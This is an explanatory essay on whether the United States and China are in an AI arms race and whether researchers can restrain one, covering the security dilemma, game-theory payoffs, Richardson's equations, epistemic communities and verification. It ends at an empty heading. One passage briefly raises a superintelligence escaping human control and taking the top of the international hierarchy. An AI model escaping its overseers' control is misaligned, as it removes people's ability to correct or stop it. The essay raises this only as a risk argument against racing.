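# Great-power arms races in AI and whether cooperation among researchers can prevent them

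## What an AI arms race is and who could stop one

An arms race is a competition in which two or more states build up their military strength in response to each other. Britain and Germany raced to build battleships before the First World War, and the United States and the Soviet Union raced to build nuclear weapons during the Cold War. Since the mid-2010s, officials, journalists and researchers have also used the phrase for artificial intelligence (AI), mostly with the United States and China in mind. Both are great powers, meaning states that can project military force worldwide, and both have large AI industries. Some of the scientists and engineers who build AI have tried to keep such a race from starting. This is difficult because the people who make a weapon possible seldom decide whether a state will have it.

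In an arms race, states arm in response to each other. Two states may modernise their forces in the same decade without racing, simply because better equipment has become available. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) distinguishes this parallel modernisation from reciprocal competition. The political scientist Michael Wallace set a stricter test in 1979, which the defence analyst Paul Scharre applies to AI in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). Wallace required abnormally fast growth in military spending on both sides at once, driven by rivalry between states that were roughly comparable in strength and whose foreign and defence policies depended heavily on each other. He took 4 to 5 per cent a year, after inflation, as normal growth, and expected more than 10 per cent in an arms race, sometimes 20 or 25. Other scholars use different thresholds, or none. Some of the disagreement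 over whether an AI arms race exists is therefore about definitions, since a competition can be an arms race in the everyday sense and still fail Wallace's test.

### Three competitions under one name

People say "AI race" for at least three different things.

The competition in military AI is the closest to an arms race proper. Armed forces use AI for purposes ranging from logistics and intelligence analysis to command support and autonomous weapons. The US Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, said that military AI "is going to be a race". Arbel and Tokson (2026) quote and dispute this remark in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, arguing that the competition has no finish line because armed forces adopt one system and then the next.

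The competition to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) does seem to have a finish line, which is partly why calling it a race is appealing. AGI is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. If it also sped up AI research, superintelligence, or AI far more capable than humans in nearly every domain, might soon follow. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) sets out this reasoning and explains why it could alarm a rival state. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have both argued that democracies should reach AGI before authoritarian states do. The competitors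 so far are mostly companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Whether the U.S. and Chinese governments have joined the race is disputed.

Companies also compete commercially, for customers, revenue and market share. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese firms competing to run good models on fewer chips, to get developers around the world to adopt them, and to put AI into phones, cars and robots. A carmaker that adds a voice assistant to its dashboard is trying to outsell other carmakers, which need not make any state feel less safe.

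The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan merges the three competitions in a single sentence, claiming that the country with the largest AI industry will set the world's AI standards and gain "broad economic and military benefits". The competitions do overlap, since the same firms, chips and models often serve all of them, but a lead in one need not carry over to another. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* counts five races and argues that the United States may be narrowly ahead in the sprint for AGI but is in a much weaker position in the other four. The remedies also differ. A treaty on autonomous weapons would not affect the contest for chatbot customers, which few people want to stop, and a halt to training larger models would not remove the drones already in service.

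### How states that only want safety end up competing

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, describes the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to be safer make another less safe and prompt it to respond. He introduces it by contrasting a householder, who can put bars on the windows without endangering the neighbors, with states, which can rarely protect themselves without threatening others. Britain, for example, needed a navy large enough to protect its shipping, but any navy of that size could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies. Every state with a coast therefore had something to fear from it, whatever the British intended.

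A rival's loss of security does not in itself harm a state, and may even help deter an attack. But as the political scientist Charles Glaser has pointed out, the rival's response can leave both sides as secure as before but poorer, or in more danger. Scharre describes a similar problem with AI. Machines can react faster than people, so if one side hands more battlefield decisions to them to gain speed, the other may feel forced to do the same, until neither has much control over how a war spreads.

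The dilemma is worse if one side might win outright. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder impose its will on all rivals. In chess, being a pawn ahead is an advantage, but being allowed five moves in a row would be decisive, because the game would be over before the opponent could answer. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with coining the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that the term became popular in US policy circles after the release of ChatGPT.

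*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that superintelligence would give a state a decisive military advantage only if it met two conditions. It would have to increase military power very suddenly, since rivals could match a gradual rise or interfere with it before it was complete. It would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, the threat of retaliation that protects even a weaker nuclear state. A technical lead alone falls far short of such an advantage. For example, the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted four years, as Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* notes.

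Whether two wary states can still hold back depends on what each would gain by breaking its word. Game theory (the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose) has two standard cases of this problem.

Suppose two shops on the same street would both like to close on Sundays. If one closes, the other does better to open and take its customers, and if one opens, the other does better to open too. So both open, and both are worse off than if they had both closed. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting (abandoning restraint) whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection.

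The other case goes back to Rousseau's story of the stag hunt. The hunters can trap a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. If one runs after a rabbit, he gets the rabbit and the others go hungry. Every hunter prefers stag to rabbit, so none has a reason to leave unless he fears that another will. Jervis adds that a hunter who voices this fear makes matters worse, because the others then have grounds to doubt him. This kind of game is called a trust dilemma. Each side does best to show restraint if the other does, but restraint is risky because the other might defect.

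Katzke and Futerman assign illustrative numbers to a trust dilemma between two states that could each build superintelligence. Changing one of those numbers, as in the right-hand column below, turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma.

| State A | State B | Value to A, trust dilemma | Value to A, prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| holds back | holds back | 10 | 10 |
| builds | holds back | 2 | 12 |
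| builds | builds | 1 | 1 |
| holds back | builds | 0 | 0 |

Let *p* be the chance, in A's judgement, that B will hold back. In the trust dilemma, holding back is worth 10*p* to A and building is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so A should hold back whenever *p* is above one in nine. In the prisoner's dilemma, building is worth 12*p* + (1 − *p*), which is more than 10*p* whatever *p* is. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but they show that the disagreement is about how much a state would gain by building alone. People who expect a clean victory would put that gain at something like 12. Katzke and Futerman would put it at something like 2, because they think that a state close to such a victory might provoke a war, lose control of what it had built, or give a few of its own citizens enough power to end its democracy.

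The one-round prisoner's dilemma is too pessimistic for states that expect to keep dealing with each other indefinitely, because defection is then no longer their only rational choice. The stag hunt, though, overestimates how far trust can prevent an arms race. Leaders cannot bind their successors, so a state may trust a rival's current government and still arm against the next one.

Planners can also overlook the best outcome in the table. Jervis found a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, before Russia did. Its author recommended building after considering what would happen if Britain alone built, if Russia alone built and if both did, but he never mentioned the possibility that neither would.

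### What AI adds to older weapons

Unlike a battleship, which is expensive, easy to see and of little use for anything but war, AI is mostly software. Scharre compares it to electricity or the internal combustion engine rather than to a missile or a tank. A model that summarises legal papers for a law firm can also summarise intercepted messages for an army.

Katzke and Futerman draw on work by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who found that arms control works best when inspectors can easily tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and when neither the economy nor the armed forces widely depend on it. AI in general meets neither condition well. Katzke and Futerman argue that a project to build superintelligence might meet them better, because it would probably need the largest data centres and no economy would yet rely on the result. They concede that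 this would change if developers learned to spread training over many sites or to train with far less hardware.

According to Rendall and colleagues, AI also "escapes easy counting", unlike planes or missiles, and current ways of measuring what AI systems can do are imprecise. Two governments could look at the same evidence, disagree about who was ahead, and each enter a war expecting to win it. The closest thing to a countable quantity is compute, the processing power used to train or run AI, which analysts usually measure in chips or total operations. But analysts can learn little from a chip count about what the owner is doing with the chips.

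AI is also quick to copy. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model built to reason at length before answering, and said little about how it worked. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model of the same kind. Arbel and Tokson argue that o1's release alone gave away the most valuable secret, that the approach worked. Competitors can also train a model on the outputs of someone else's model, a technique called distillation. In stealth aircraft, by contrast, a lead has lasted for decades because it depends on factories and on skills that are hard to write down.

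If rivals can copy an advance within months, there is less to gain from racing. But a group that decides to hold back cannot stop others from using a method once anyone has published it. Such difficulties may help explain why Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) argues that traditional arms control is poorly suited to AGI.

### Who could hold back

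Restraint could come from researchers, from companies or from governments.

Cooperation among researchers means agreements, shared work, joint warnings or joint refusals among scientists and engineers across labs or countries, without their governments as parties. Researchers can withhold their labour, and they can change what governments believe. Political scientists call a network of experts who share a view of a problem and carry it into government policy an epistemic community. One of its usual channels is the track 2 dialogue, in which private experts from rival countries talk to each other. (Track 1 is talks between governments, and track 1.5 mixes the two.)

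Companies can adopt common safety tests, delay a release or refuse certain customers. Governments have the widest range of tools. They can agree on a moratorium, which halts a defined kind of AI development, and on verification, which uses inspections, sensors or records to check that each party keeps the agreement. Or they can settle for confidence-building measures, such as a hotline or advance notice of tests, which make the parties less likely to misread each other but don't limit arms.

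When researchers or companies show restraint, their employers or government customers need not do the same. In 2015 a group of prominent AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter on autonomous weapons, in which they described the key question as whether to start a global AI arms race or prevent one. Six years later, Scharre observed that many nations were working to apply AI for military advantage. This could have happened without any signatory breaking a promise, because a signature commits only the person who signs. The employer can hire somebody else, and a defence ministry can go to another supplier.

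Authority works better from the top down, since a government can forbid its own companies to do something and a company can give orders to its staff, but no one has authority over governments. Scharre draws a comparison with financial markets, where high-speed automated trading has contributed to sudden crashes and regulators now halt trading when prices move too fast. States have no such regulator, so they would have to restrain themselves.

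### Five answers

People give five main answers to whether cooperation can prevent an AI arms race, and some of them are compatible.

Some argue that states will race no matter what researchers agree to. A government that fears falling behind will find other scientists if its own refuse, and it cannot rely on promises that foreign scientists have no power to keep.

Others think researchers can hold back a race, because governments depend on a fairly small number of people to build advanced AI and explain its dangers.

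Another view is that talk of a race largely creates it. Arbel and Tokson argue that when one country hurries because it believes there is a race, the other sees this as a threat and speeds up too. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how politicians and company leaders use an "arms race frame" to resist regulation at home.

A fourth group thinks governments could limit the race by agreement. Katzke and Futerman, for example, argue that if two states would both lose by racing to superintelligence, each has reason to stay out as long as it can check that the other is staying out too.

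Deterrence might keep the race stable even if nobody ends it. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* presents a scheme called MAIM (mutual assured AI malfunction), in which the United States would warn that it will retaliate against any rival's destabilising AI project, especially one aimed at superintelligence.

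## The case that states will race whatever researchers agree

People who think great powers will race over AI usually start from anarchy, the term in international relations for the absence of any authority above states. A government that wrongly trusts a rival has nobody to appeal to, so it prepares for the worst. The philosopher David Chalmers discussed with cadets and staff at West Point, the US Army's academy, whether the American military might try to prevent the creation of very advanced AI because of its dangers. The cadets and staff agreed that it would not, because prevention would only make it more likely that a foreign power created it first (Chalmers 2010, quoted in Tomasik 2013, *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*).

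This argument doesn't require anyone to want a race, and it applies whatever scientists have promised each other. Its strength depends on how sharply states react to each other's arms and how much a government needs any particular researcher.

### When rivals react most sharply

Jervis named two conditions that decide how bad the security dilemma gets.

Whether an arms build-up continues depends partly on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. Jervis put this partly in terms of money, asking whether it takes more or less than a dollar of defences to offset each dollar a rival spends on forces that could attack. If it takes less, a state can restore its safety with a smaller increase than the one that alarmed it, the rival's next increase is smaller again, and the build-up gradually stops. If it takes more, the increases can keep growing.

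The other condition is whether states can tell defensive arms from offensive ones. If they can, a government can protect itself without alarming others. If they can't, and attack also has the advantage, even states that only want to be left alone have to arm as aggressors do, so their neighbours can't tell that they are peaceful.

Leaders' beliefs about these conditions matter as much as the facts. Bismarck's wars had been quick, with fairly small losses, and before 1914 most European leaders expected the next war to be the same. They sharply raised their defence budgets in response to each other, and on land each side thought it had to strike first. They were wrong, because trenches and machine guns gave defenders the advantage. The same countries' navies already knew that submarines, mines and coastal fortifications protected a fleet in harbour, so they began the war by preparing to defend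 themselves.

Analysts disagree about whether AI favours attackers. Rendall and colleagues report fears that it could help to invent biological weapons, or find and destroy the submarines and mobile launchers on which nuclear retaliation depends. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could defeat even methods devised by a superintelligence. The war in Ukraine provides evidence for both views. In *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, Ferguson (2026) describes a front line twenty miles wide where drones, increasingly under AI control, have stopped a much larger army from advancing, which seems to favour defenders. But Ukrainian drones also strike targets up to 1,000 miles away, including Russia's oil industry, so attackers seem to do better at long range.

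It is hard to tell defensive uses of AI from offensive ones. The owner of a program that finds flaws in software can use it to repair them or to break in through them, and an outsider who knows only that the program exists cannot tell which the owner intends. A state could also use the explosive drones in a defensive "drone wall" to attack.

AI therefore meets one of Jervis's conditions for a severe dilemma fairly clearly and may or may not meet the other, and that uncertainty is not very reassuring. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack, and finds that their welfare first falls and then rises as the attacker's advantage grows. They do best when defence is much stronger, because a few arms are then enough to keep the peace.

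Jervis also asked what a state would lose if it held back and its rival didn't. A state that could survive being cheated can wait and see. When Americans argued over whether to rush the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the United States would be safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead for a while, but supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly bring catastrophe. Anyone who expects superintelligence to bring a decisive strategic advantage is in the supporters' position, and will not want to wait for proof that the other side is building it.

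### Richardson's equations

The British physicist Lewis Fry Richardson put this kind of reaction into mathematics in the first half of the twentieth century. Jervis remarks that his theory fits the years before 1914 well. Let *x* be the arms of one state and *y* the arms of its rival. Their rates of change are:

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

The first state adds arms in proportion to what its rival has (*k* measures how strongly it reacts). The cost of the arms it already has slows it down (*a*). It also has a standing reason to arm, such as an old grievance or an ambition, which would remain even if the rival had no arms (*g*). In the second equation, *l*, *b* and *h* play the same roles for the rival.

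The build-up settles if *ab* is greater than *kl*, meaning cost restrains the two states more than fear drives them. Setting both rates to zero gives the final level, which for the first state is (*bg* + *kh*) / (*ab* − *kl*).

Suppose that *a*, *b*, *g* and *h* are all 1, and that the two states react to each other equally strongly.

| Strength of reaction (*k* and *l*) | Level at which each side settles |
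|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 1.1 | none: arms grow without limit |

If each side's reaction to the other's arms is set at 0.9 and each has 10 units, the rival's arms add 9 to the pressure to build, grievance adds 1, and cost subtracts 10, so both stockpiles stay the same size. At 1.1, the pressure to build at that level is 12, and cost offsets only 10 of it. At 100 units the figures are 111 and 100, and the gap keeps widening. So a fairly small increase in how nervous the two governments are can turn an expensive standoff into a runaway race, even if neither becomes more hostile.

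Where would researchers come into this? Friendly contact between scientists might lower *g* and *h*. If *k* and *l* are 0.9, reducing the grievances from 1 to 0.1 brings the final level down from 10 to 1, which is a large gain. If *k* and *l* are 1.1, it only delays the race. (Real goodwill, a negative *g* and *h*, could do more. At −1, two equally armed states that start below 10 units would disarm, while two that start above 10 would still race. Timing would then matter a great deal.)

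Researchers who refused to work on weapons would make arming more expensive, which raises *a* and *b*. In the runaway case, values above 1.1 would be enough to stop the race. So Richardson's equations do not prove that researchers are powerless. That conclusion also requires showing that they cannot keep the cost up for long.

The equations are also only a rough model. Richardson meant them to describe what people would do if they did not stop to think, and governments sometimes do stop to think. It isn't clear what *x* should stand for either, because AI is so hard to count.

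### Why researchers' promises do not bind a state

Suppose half of a country's best AI researchers refuse military work. The government can hire from the other half, go to another supplier or train new researchers. If it thinks the matter urgent, it can also conscript people, classify their work and forbid them to discuss it with foreigners. Each of these takes time and money, but the government only has to succeed once for the refusal to fail.

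Tomasik expected that the US military would at some point confiscate advanced AI research from a company such as Google or Facebook, unless the military was already secretly ahead. He cited the Manhattan Project, the space race and ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, as evidence that the American government can produce technical breakthroughs when it tries hard enough. He allowed for three exceptions: AI might improve too suddenly for anyone to react, its developers might hide, or they might move to a country that would protect them.

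More than a decade later, private companies still build the leading American models. The Free Press reports that President Trump signed an executive order asking some of them to let the government review powerful new models 30 days before release, which is far less than confiscation. This counts against Tomasik's forecast but less against the general argument, since a government can buy the technology instead of seizing it.

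Governments also made their plans without waiting for researchers to agree. In July 2017 China's State Council published a national AI plan which promised that all kinds of AI technology would "become quickly embedded in the field of national defense innovation", as quoted in *The Future of Destruction* by HDIAC, an information centre of the US Defense Department. The Pentagon's 2018 strategy proposed to speed up the adoption of AI through "a culture of experimentation and calculated risk taking", according to Slayton (2020) in *The Promise and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*. Both documents came within about three years of the researchers' open letter on autonomous weapons. The signatories had warned that a global arms race would be "virtually inevitable" if any major military power pushed ahead with such weapons (quoted in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*), so their hopes depended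 on what governments did. Neither plan was only about autonomous weapons, so the plans do not show that the race the signatories feared had begun, but they do show how little the letter constrained governments.

A promise not to build weapons also doesn't cover most of what an army needs, because so much civilian AI has military uses. A scientist who wanted to keep all militarily useful work from the army would have to stop publishing most of her research, and few have offered to do that.

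Researchers also cannot check on each other across borders. An American and a Chinese scientist may both keep their word and know nothing about a classified laboratory in either country. Ferguson argues that even governments would find reliable verification "nearly impossible", because people can hide or falsify software and training data fairly easily. He probably overstates this for the largest projects, since big data centres are hard to hide. But a network of scientists lacks the satellites and intelligence services that governments can use to verify a treaty.

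A voluntary promise is even weaker when many groups have to keep it. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that counted 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. If each programme independently had a 98 per cent chance of keeping a promise to hold back, the chance that all 72 would keep it would be 0.98 to the power of 72, or about 23 per cent. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. When any one of many actors can go ahead alone, the least cautious one decides for everybody. The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because most of those programmes could not afford to build a frontier model. A promise among the few that could would be more likely to hold.

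Tomasik also quotes discouraging evidence about treaties between governments. The arms control scholar Ted Greenwood wrote in 1986 that no agreement had stopped a technological change that the United States wanted and was able to pursue while the agreement lasted. If formal treaties did so little to hold back new technology, private promises would presumably do less. But Greenwood was writing about agreements between the superpowers, and Tomasik notes successful bans on biological weapons, chemical weapons and blinding lasers.

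The weakest part of the argument is its assumption that governments can quickly replace researchers who refuse. If only a few hundred people can do the most advanced work, a refusal by many of them could delay a government for years, and in Richardson's terms it would raise the cost of arming throughout.

### Two reasons to think the race is built in

Some writers argue that a race follows from the history of AI or the structure of world politics, which goes beyond the claim that researchers lack power.

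In *It's already too late to stop the AI arms race*, Geist (2016) responded to the campaign to ban autonomous weapons, whose supporters hoped that a ban could stop AI from becoming a new field of military competition. Geist argued that it already was one, because AI research and defence had been connected from early on. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has long been a major funder of the field. He also thought that the campaign's target was too narrow, since some of the riskiest military uses of AI do not select or attack anything. For example, a ban on autonomous weapons would not cover software that helped a navy find its opponent's missile submarines, but such software could make a nuclear state fear that it was about to lose its ability to retaliate.

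Geist's second point seems stronger than his first. A long history of military funding shows that armed forces want AI, but not that they have been arming in response to each other. Geist still wanted researchers to develop a security culture, monitor new AI weapons and begin informal talks with foreign colleagues, which governments could later build on to reach arms control agreements.

The structural argument leaves less for researchers to do. The political scientist John Mearsheimer's theory of offensive realism holds that great powers try to gain as much power as they can, because none can be sure what the others intend and the safest position is to be stronger than everyone else. Maurizio Tinnirello applied the theory to AI in a 2019 book chapter on global hegemony. Rendall and colleagues cite him for the point that a state with superintelligence could turn international anarchy into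 a hierarchy with itself at the top.

If offensive realism is right, reassurance won't help much. The states in Jervis's argument arm because they are afraid, so making them less afraid should slow them down. He also listed conditions under which they cooperate, which makes his work hard to use as support for the claim that a race is inevitable. An offensive realist, though, would expect even a fairly secure state to pursue superintelligence, because with it the state might never have to be afraid again. Such a state would care little about what its scientists had agreed with foreign researchers.

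But this gives states a reason to race only if they expect to control what they build. Rendall and colleagues object that a superintelligence that escaped human control might end up at the top of the hierarchy itself. A government that took this possibility seriously would see much less to gain from racing, even if it cared only about power.

### From prediction to policy

People often slide from predicting that states will race to advising a state to race, but either the prediction or the advice can be right without the other. Geist believed that a race was under way and wanted to manage it. Ferguson wants the United States and Europe to arm much faster and complains that they aren't doing so. By his account, the Pentagon's "drone dominance" plan aimed for 300,000 drones by 2027, about a twentieth of what Ukraine makes, even though the war there had been showing for years what drones could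 do. If he is right, states don't always react sharply to new weapons, and slow procurement can restrain them without anyone intending it.

The best-known advice to race came from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, in a series of essays in June 2024. He expected superintelligence to bring a decisive economic and military advantage, and feared that an authoritarian state that got it first could make its rule permanent. He also accepted that superintelligence would be dangerous to build, but saw this as another reason to be ahead, because "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", as Rendall and colleagues quote him. A country a year ahead of its rival could spend six months making its systems safe and still be first, while a country two weeks ahead would have to choose between safety and winning. Once its lead was secure, the United States could set up an international safety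 regime from a position of strength.

This argument has some merit, because a state that is behind falls further behind if it slows down, while one that is ahead can at least choose to wait. *Against racing to AGI* also grants that some safety research may need more capable systems, both to study and to use as assistants, so a general slowdown might delay that research too.

The plan works only if the leading state can keep its lead, is willing to give up some of it, and can use the rest to secure an agreement. Critics doubt each of these conditions.

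A lead in AI is hard to keep because a rival can steal the model behind it. *Against racing to AGI*, by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, refers to a five-level security scale on which a developer at the top level can withstand the best-resourced state attackers. The paper puts AI companies at about level two or three and considers it very unlikely that any could reach level four or five within a few months. A rival that copied a finished model would erase the lead at once if it had the skill to run and improve the model.

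The leading state might also never use its lead to pause for safety work. After years of avoiding rules that slowed its developers, it would have to stop them just when success seemed closest. Much safety research consists of tests that show when a system is too dangerous to develop further or release, which are of little use to a developer that cannot stop. Rendall and colleagues add that Aschenbrenner assumed Washington would care about a safety regime, whereas the current Trump administration has promised "global AI dominance" and shown little concern for whether superintelligence would do what people want.

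The last step troubles Rendall and colleagues most. China would have to let the United States pull ahead without starting a preventive war. The United States would then have to frighten China, a nuclear power, into accepting its terms, or disarm it without suffering unbearable losses. They also share Katzke and Futerman's worry that the winner's own democracy might not survive.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that racing uses up the time that a lead is supposed to provide. If a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study systems at each level of capability. Suppose levels arrive two years apart without a race and one year apart with one. A state that gained a three-month lead by racing and spent all of it on safety would have fifteen months for that work, compared with twenty-four without the race.

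Aschenbrenner could reply that the twenty-four months were never available. If China races anyway, the choice is between twelve months without a lead and fifteen with one, so racing is better. *Against racing to AGI* takes no position on what a state should do if it is certain that its opponent will race no matter what. It argues that no state is in that situation, because a government that races helps to convince its opponent that it must race too, while one that holds back makes the opponent less likely to start. Aschenbrenner's advice is right only if Beijing would race to superintelligence whatever Washington did, and Rendall and colleagues do not think Beijing is clearly racing even now.

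## The case that researchers can hold a race back

The case for researchers' influence rests on governments' dependence on them. Governments can replace AI researchers who refuse to work for them, but only slowly, and they also rely on researchers to tell them what the technology can do and how it might go wrong. Most people who make this argument claim only that researchers can change what governments want or what they can agree on, and that governments would still have to restrain the race themselves.

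Researchers could try to hold back an arms race in five ways. They could withhold their labour or discoveries, adopt common rules for their own work, change governments' estimate of the danger, keep private channels open between rival countries, or build the tools governments would need to check whether countries are keeping to an agreement.

### Refusals and common rules

A refusal works by delay, so it helps only if the skills are scarce and the two governments use the extra time to negotiate. It also matters whether researchers refuse in both countries. In Richardson's runaway case, each side reacts to the other with a strength of 1.1, and every other parameter is 1. Suppose only the first country's researchers refuse, which raises its cost of arming (*a*) from 1 to 1.5. Then *ab* (1.5) is greater than *kl* (1.21), so the race stops, with the first country at about 7.2 units of arms and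 its rival at about 9. The refusal would end the race but leave the researchers' own country weaker, so their government would have a strong reason to undo it.

A research team that withholds a dangerous method delays others only until someone rediscovers it. If the team withholds the method from foreigners but not from its own government, it helps one side race.

Common rules require less of people. Researchers might agree, for example, to test every large model for certain dangerous abilities and to stop training if they find them. Employers can accept such a rule if their competitors follow it too, and a government can later make it law without much resistance from companies that already comply. But outsiders have to be able to see when somebody breaks the rule, and it has to cover military laboratories, which a government can easily exempt.

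*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) argues that shared protocols are one of the safer things for rivals to work on, because they mostly write down what both sides already know. A common definition of an "AI incident", for instance, would let two countries compare their accident records. The paper also warns that states and companies use standard-setting to advance their own interests. Chinese organisations have pushed favourable standards through the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, and China has then enforced them on foreign companies. But the paper describes this as the exception and argues that the most influential standards bodies still work well.

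### Changing what governments believe

The argument that states will race assumes that a government knows what it would gain by racing, but with superintelligence it may not. A leader who cannot judge this herself has to ask someone else, and whether she thinks she is in a trust dilemma or a prisoner's dilemma depends on the answer.

The theory of epistemic communities is about the experts whom policymakers consult. Haas (1992), in *Introduction: Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination*, defines such a community by what its members share: values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes what, standards for judging evidence, and a project of applying their knowledge to policy. He distinguishes it from a lobby. When governments argued over whaling, the whale biologists were an epistemic community, but the industry's managers and the environmental campaigners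 were not. The biologists would have withdrawn from the debate if new evidence had undermined their theory, while the other two groups would have carried on.

Haas describes how such a group gains influence. Leaders face a problem they do not understand, though they often admit this only in a crisis. The experts explain what is causing the problem and which policies would fail. This narrows the leaders' options and sometimes changes what they think their country's interests are. Some of the experts then take posts in ministries and international organisations, so their views outlast the crisis. A government that the experts have persuaded can also press their views on other governments.

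In *The emergence of cooperation*, Adler (1992) applies this to nuclear weapons. Nobody had fought a war in which both sides had them, so leaders relied on theories and models from a group of American strategists and scientists instead of experience. The group concluded, among other things, that defences against missiles could be dangerous. If one side could shield itself from retaliation, it might be tempted to strike first, and the other side would build more missiles to get through the shield. The US government adopted the group's ideas as the basis for negotiations, the ideas spread to the Soviet Union, and in 1972 the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited such defences.

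According to Adler, the strategists not only supplied a theory but also helped to work out bargaining positions, proposed ways of verifying a treaty, and suggested when the parties should review it and on what conditions they could withdraw. Some became "full partners" of politicians and military officers in making policy. They worked mostly within their own country, persuading their government first, and contact with Soviet experts helped to carry the ideas abroad. If AI follows the same pattern, an American researcher who wants to restrain a race may achieve more in Washington than at a conference with Chinese colleagues, at least at first.

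Leaders had no experience of nuclear war, but they had seen what happened to Hiroshima. Leaders have no experience of superintelligence either, and Rendall and colleagues think that policymakers who lack concrete evidence about it are likely to dismiss it as science fiction.

AI researchers also disagree more than an epistemic community should. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40 per cent of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. For Haas, an epistemic community can be smaller than a whole profession. He writes that the followers of Keynes might be one, though economists in general are not. A group of AI researchers who agreed about the danger could qualify too, but a government that disliked its advice could easily find other experts.

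Haas claims only limited influence for experts. Governments still choose the policy, and the distribution of power between states limits what any network of experts can achieve. Leaders sometimes consult experts only to justify a policy they already want, or to have someone to blame if it fails, though these experts sometimes take the policy further than the leaders intended. Haas also draws on political scientist John Ikenberry's study of the economic settlement after the Second World War, in which experts could agree only on matters removed from political conflict. AI policy between the United States and China is much more exposed to such conflict.

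*Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) found that most of the research on the theory had looked narrowly at groups of scientists and at single cases. The reliance on single cases weakens the evidence for the theory, because they can show how experts succeed but reveal little about how often experts fail.

Success may not last, either. The economist Thomas Schelling was one of the main theorists of arms control, and the 1972 agreements matched his view that its purpose was to keep the nuclear balance stable. Cameron recounts that by 1985 Schelling was complaining that arms control had "gone off the tracks".

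### Keeping a private channel open

Persuading one government of an idea does nothing to slow an arms race if the rival never hears the idea or thinks it is a trick. During the Cold War, scientists from both sides met privately at the Pugwash conferences, which began in the 1950s. At first the Soviet participants did not accept that limiting missile defences could make both countries safer. Their American colleagues worked hard to persuade them, according to Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019), in *Article Review Forum No. 852*.

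Drawing on Russian archives and interviews, Evangelista (1999) argues in *Unarmed Forces* that contacts with foreign scientists and activists sometimes played a crucial part in Soviet decisions on nuclear testing, missile defence and conventional forces. In his account, these foreigners brought information and ideas into a closed society, which strengthened the case for moderate responses over hard-line ones.

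How much researchers could achieve depended on how the state worked. In Russian Peace and Democracy's interview *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*, Evangelista explained that until about 1989 civilians had difficulty reaching the top Soviet leaders. Those who did could have a large effect, because few people made the decisions and hardly anyone else could block them. It is easier to get a hearing in an open political system, but legislators, companies and rival ministries can all obstruct the proposal afterwards. China is also highly centralised, so if the argument carries over, a few Chinese scientists whom the leadership trusts would matter more than a letter with hundreds of foreign signatures.

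Scientists who serve as private channels between countries are rarely independent of their governments. Evangelista and colleagues note that American members of Pugwash sometimes kept in close touch with the White House because this made their foreign counterparts take them more seriously. In the early 1960s the State Department barred advisers to the US arms control agency from pursuing contacts with Soviet scientists through Pugwash, and the Chinese government kept political control of its delegation. A private channel can therefore carry a government's position as well as a scientist's own opinion. This makes it a poor way to find out what a foreign researcher thinks, though it may still be a good way to get an argument to her government.

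### Building the means to check an agreement

Verification can give a state in a trust dilemma the confidence to hold back, and researchers can start work on it before governments have agreed to anything. (In a prisoner's dilemma, knowing that the rival is holding back is not enough. The state must also expect the rival to catch it if it cheats, and to respond.)

The tools are at an early stage. Bucknall and colleagues discuss methods for confirming how much compute a developer used in a training run, or whether it trained a model on a particular dataset. They also discuss mathematical proofs that a system will behave as its designers specified, but the methods for producing these proofs do not yet work on language models.

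Rivals have good reason to develop such tools together, since each is more likely to trust a device that it helped to design. However, one side might hide a flaw in the device that let it fake compliance. To guard against this, Bucknall and colleagues suggest working in the open and paying rewards to people who find flaws. Inspectors could also see more than they should, such as a data centre's security measures. The Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory, dealt with a similar problem by allowing only certified sensors of an agreed resolution, so each country knew in advance what the others could see.

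All this helps only if governments want an agreement. Even a perfect method of counting chips would not stop two states from racing if both preferred to.

### Safety research with a rival

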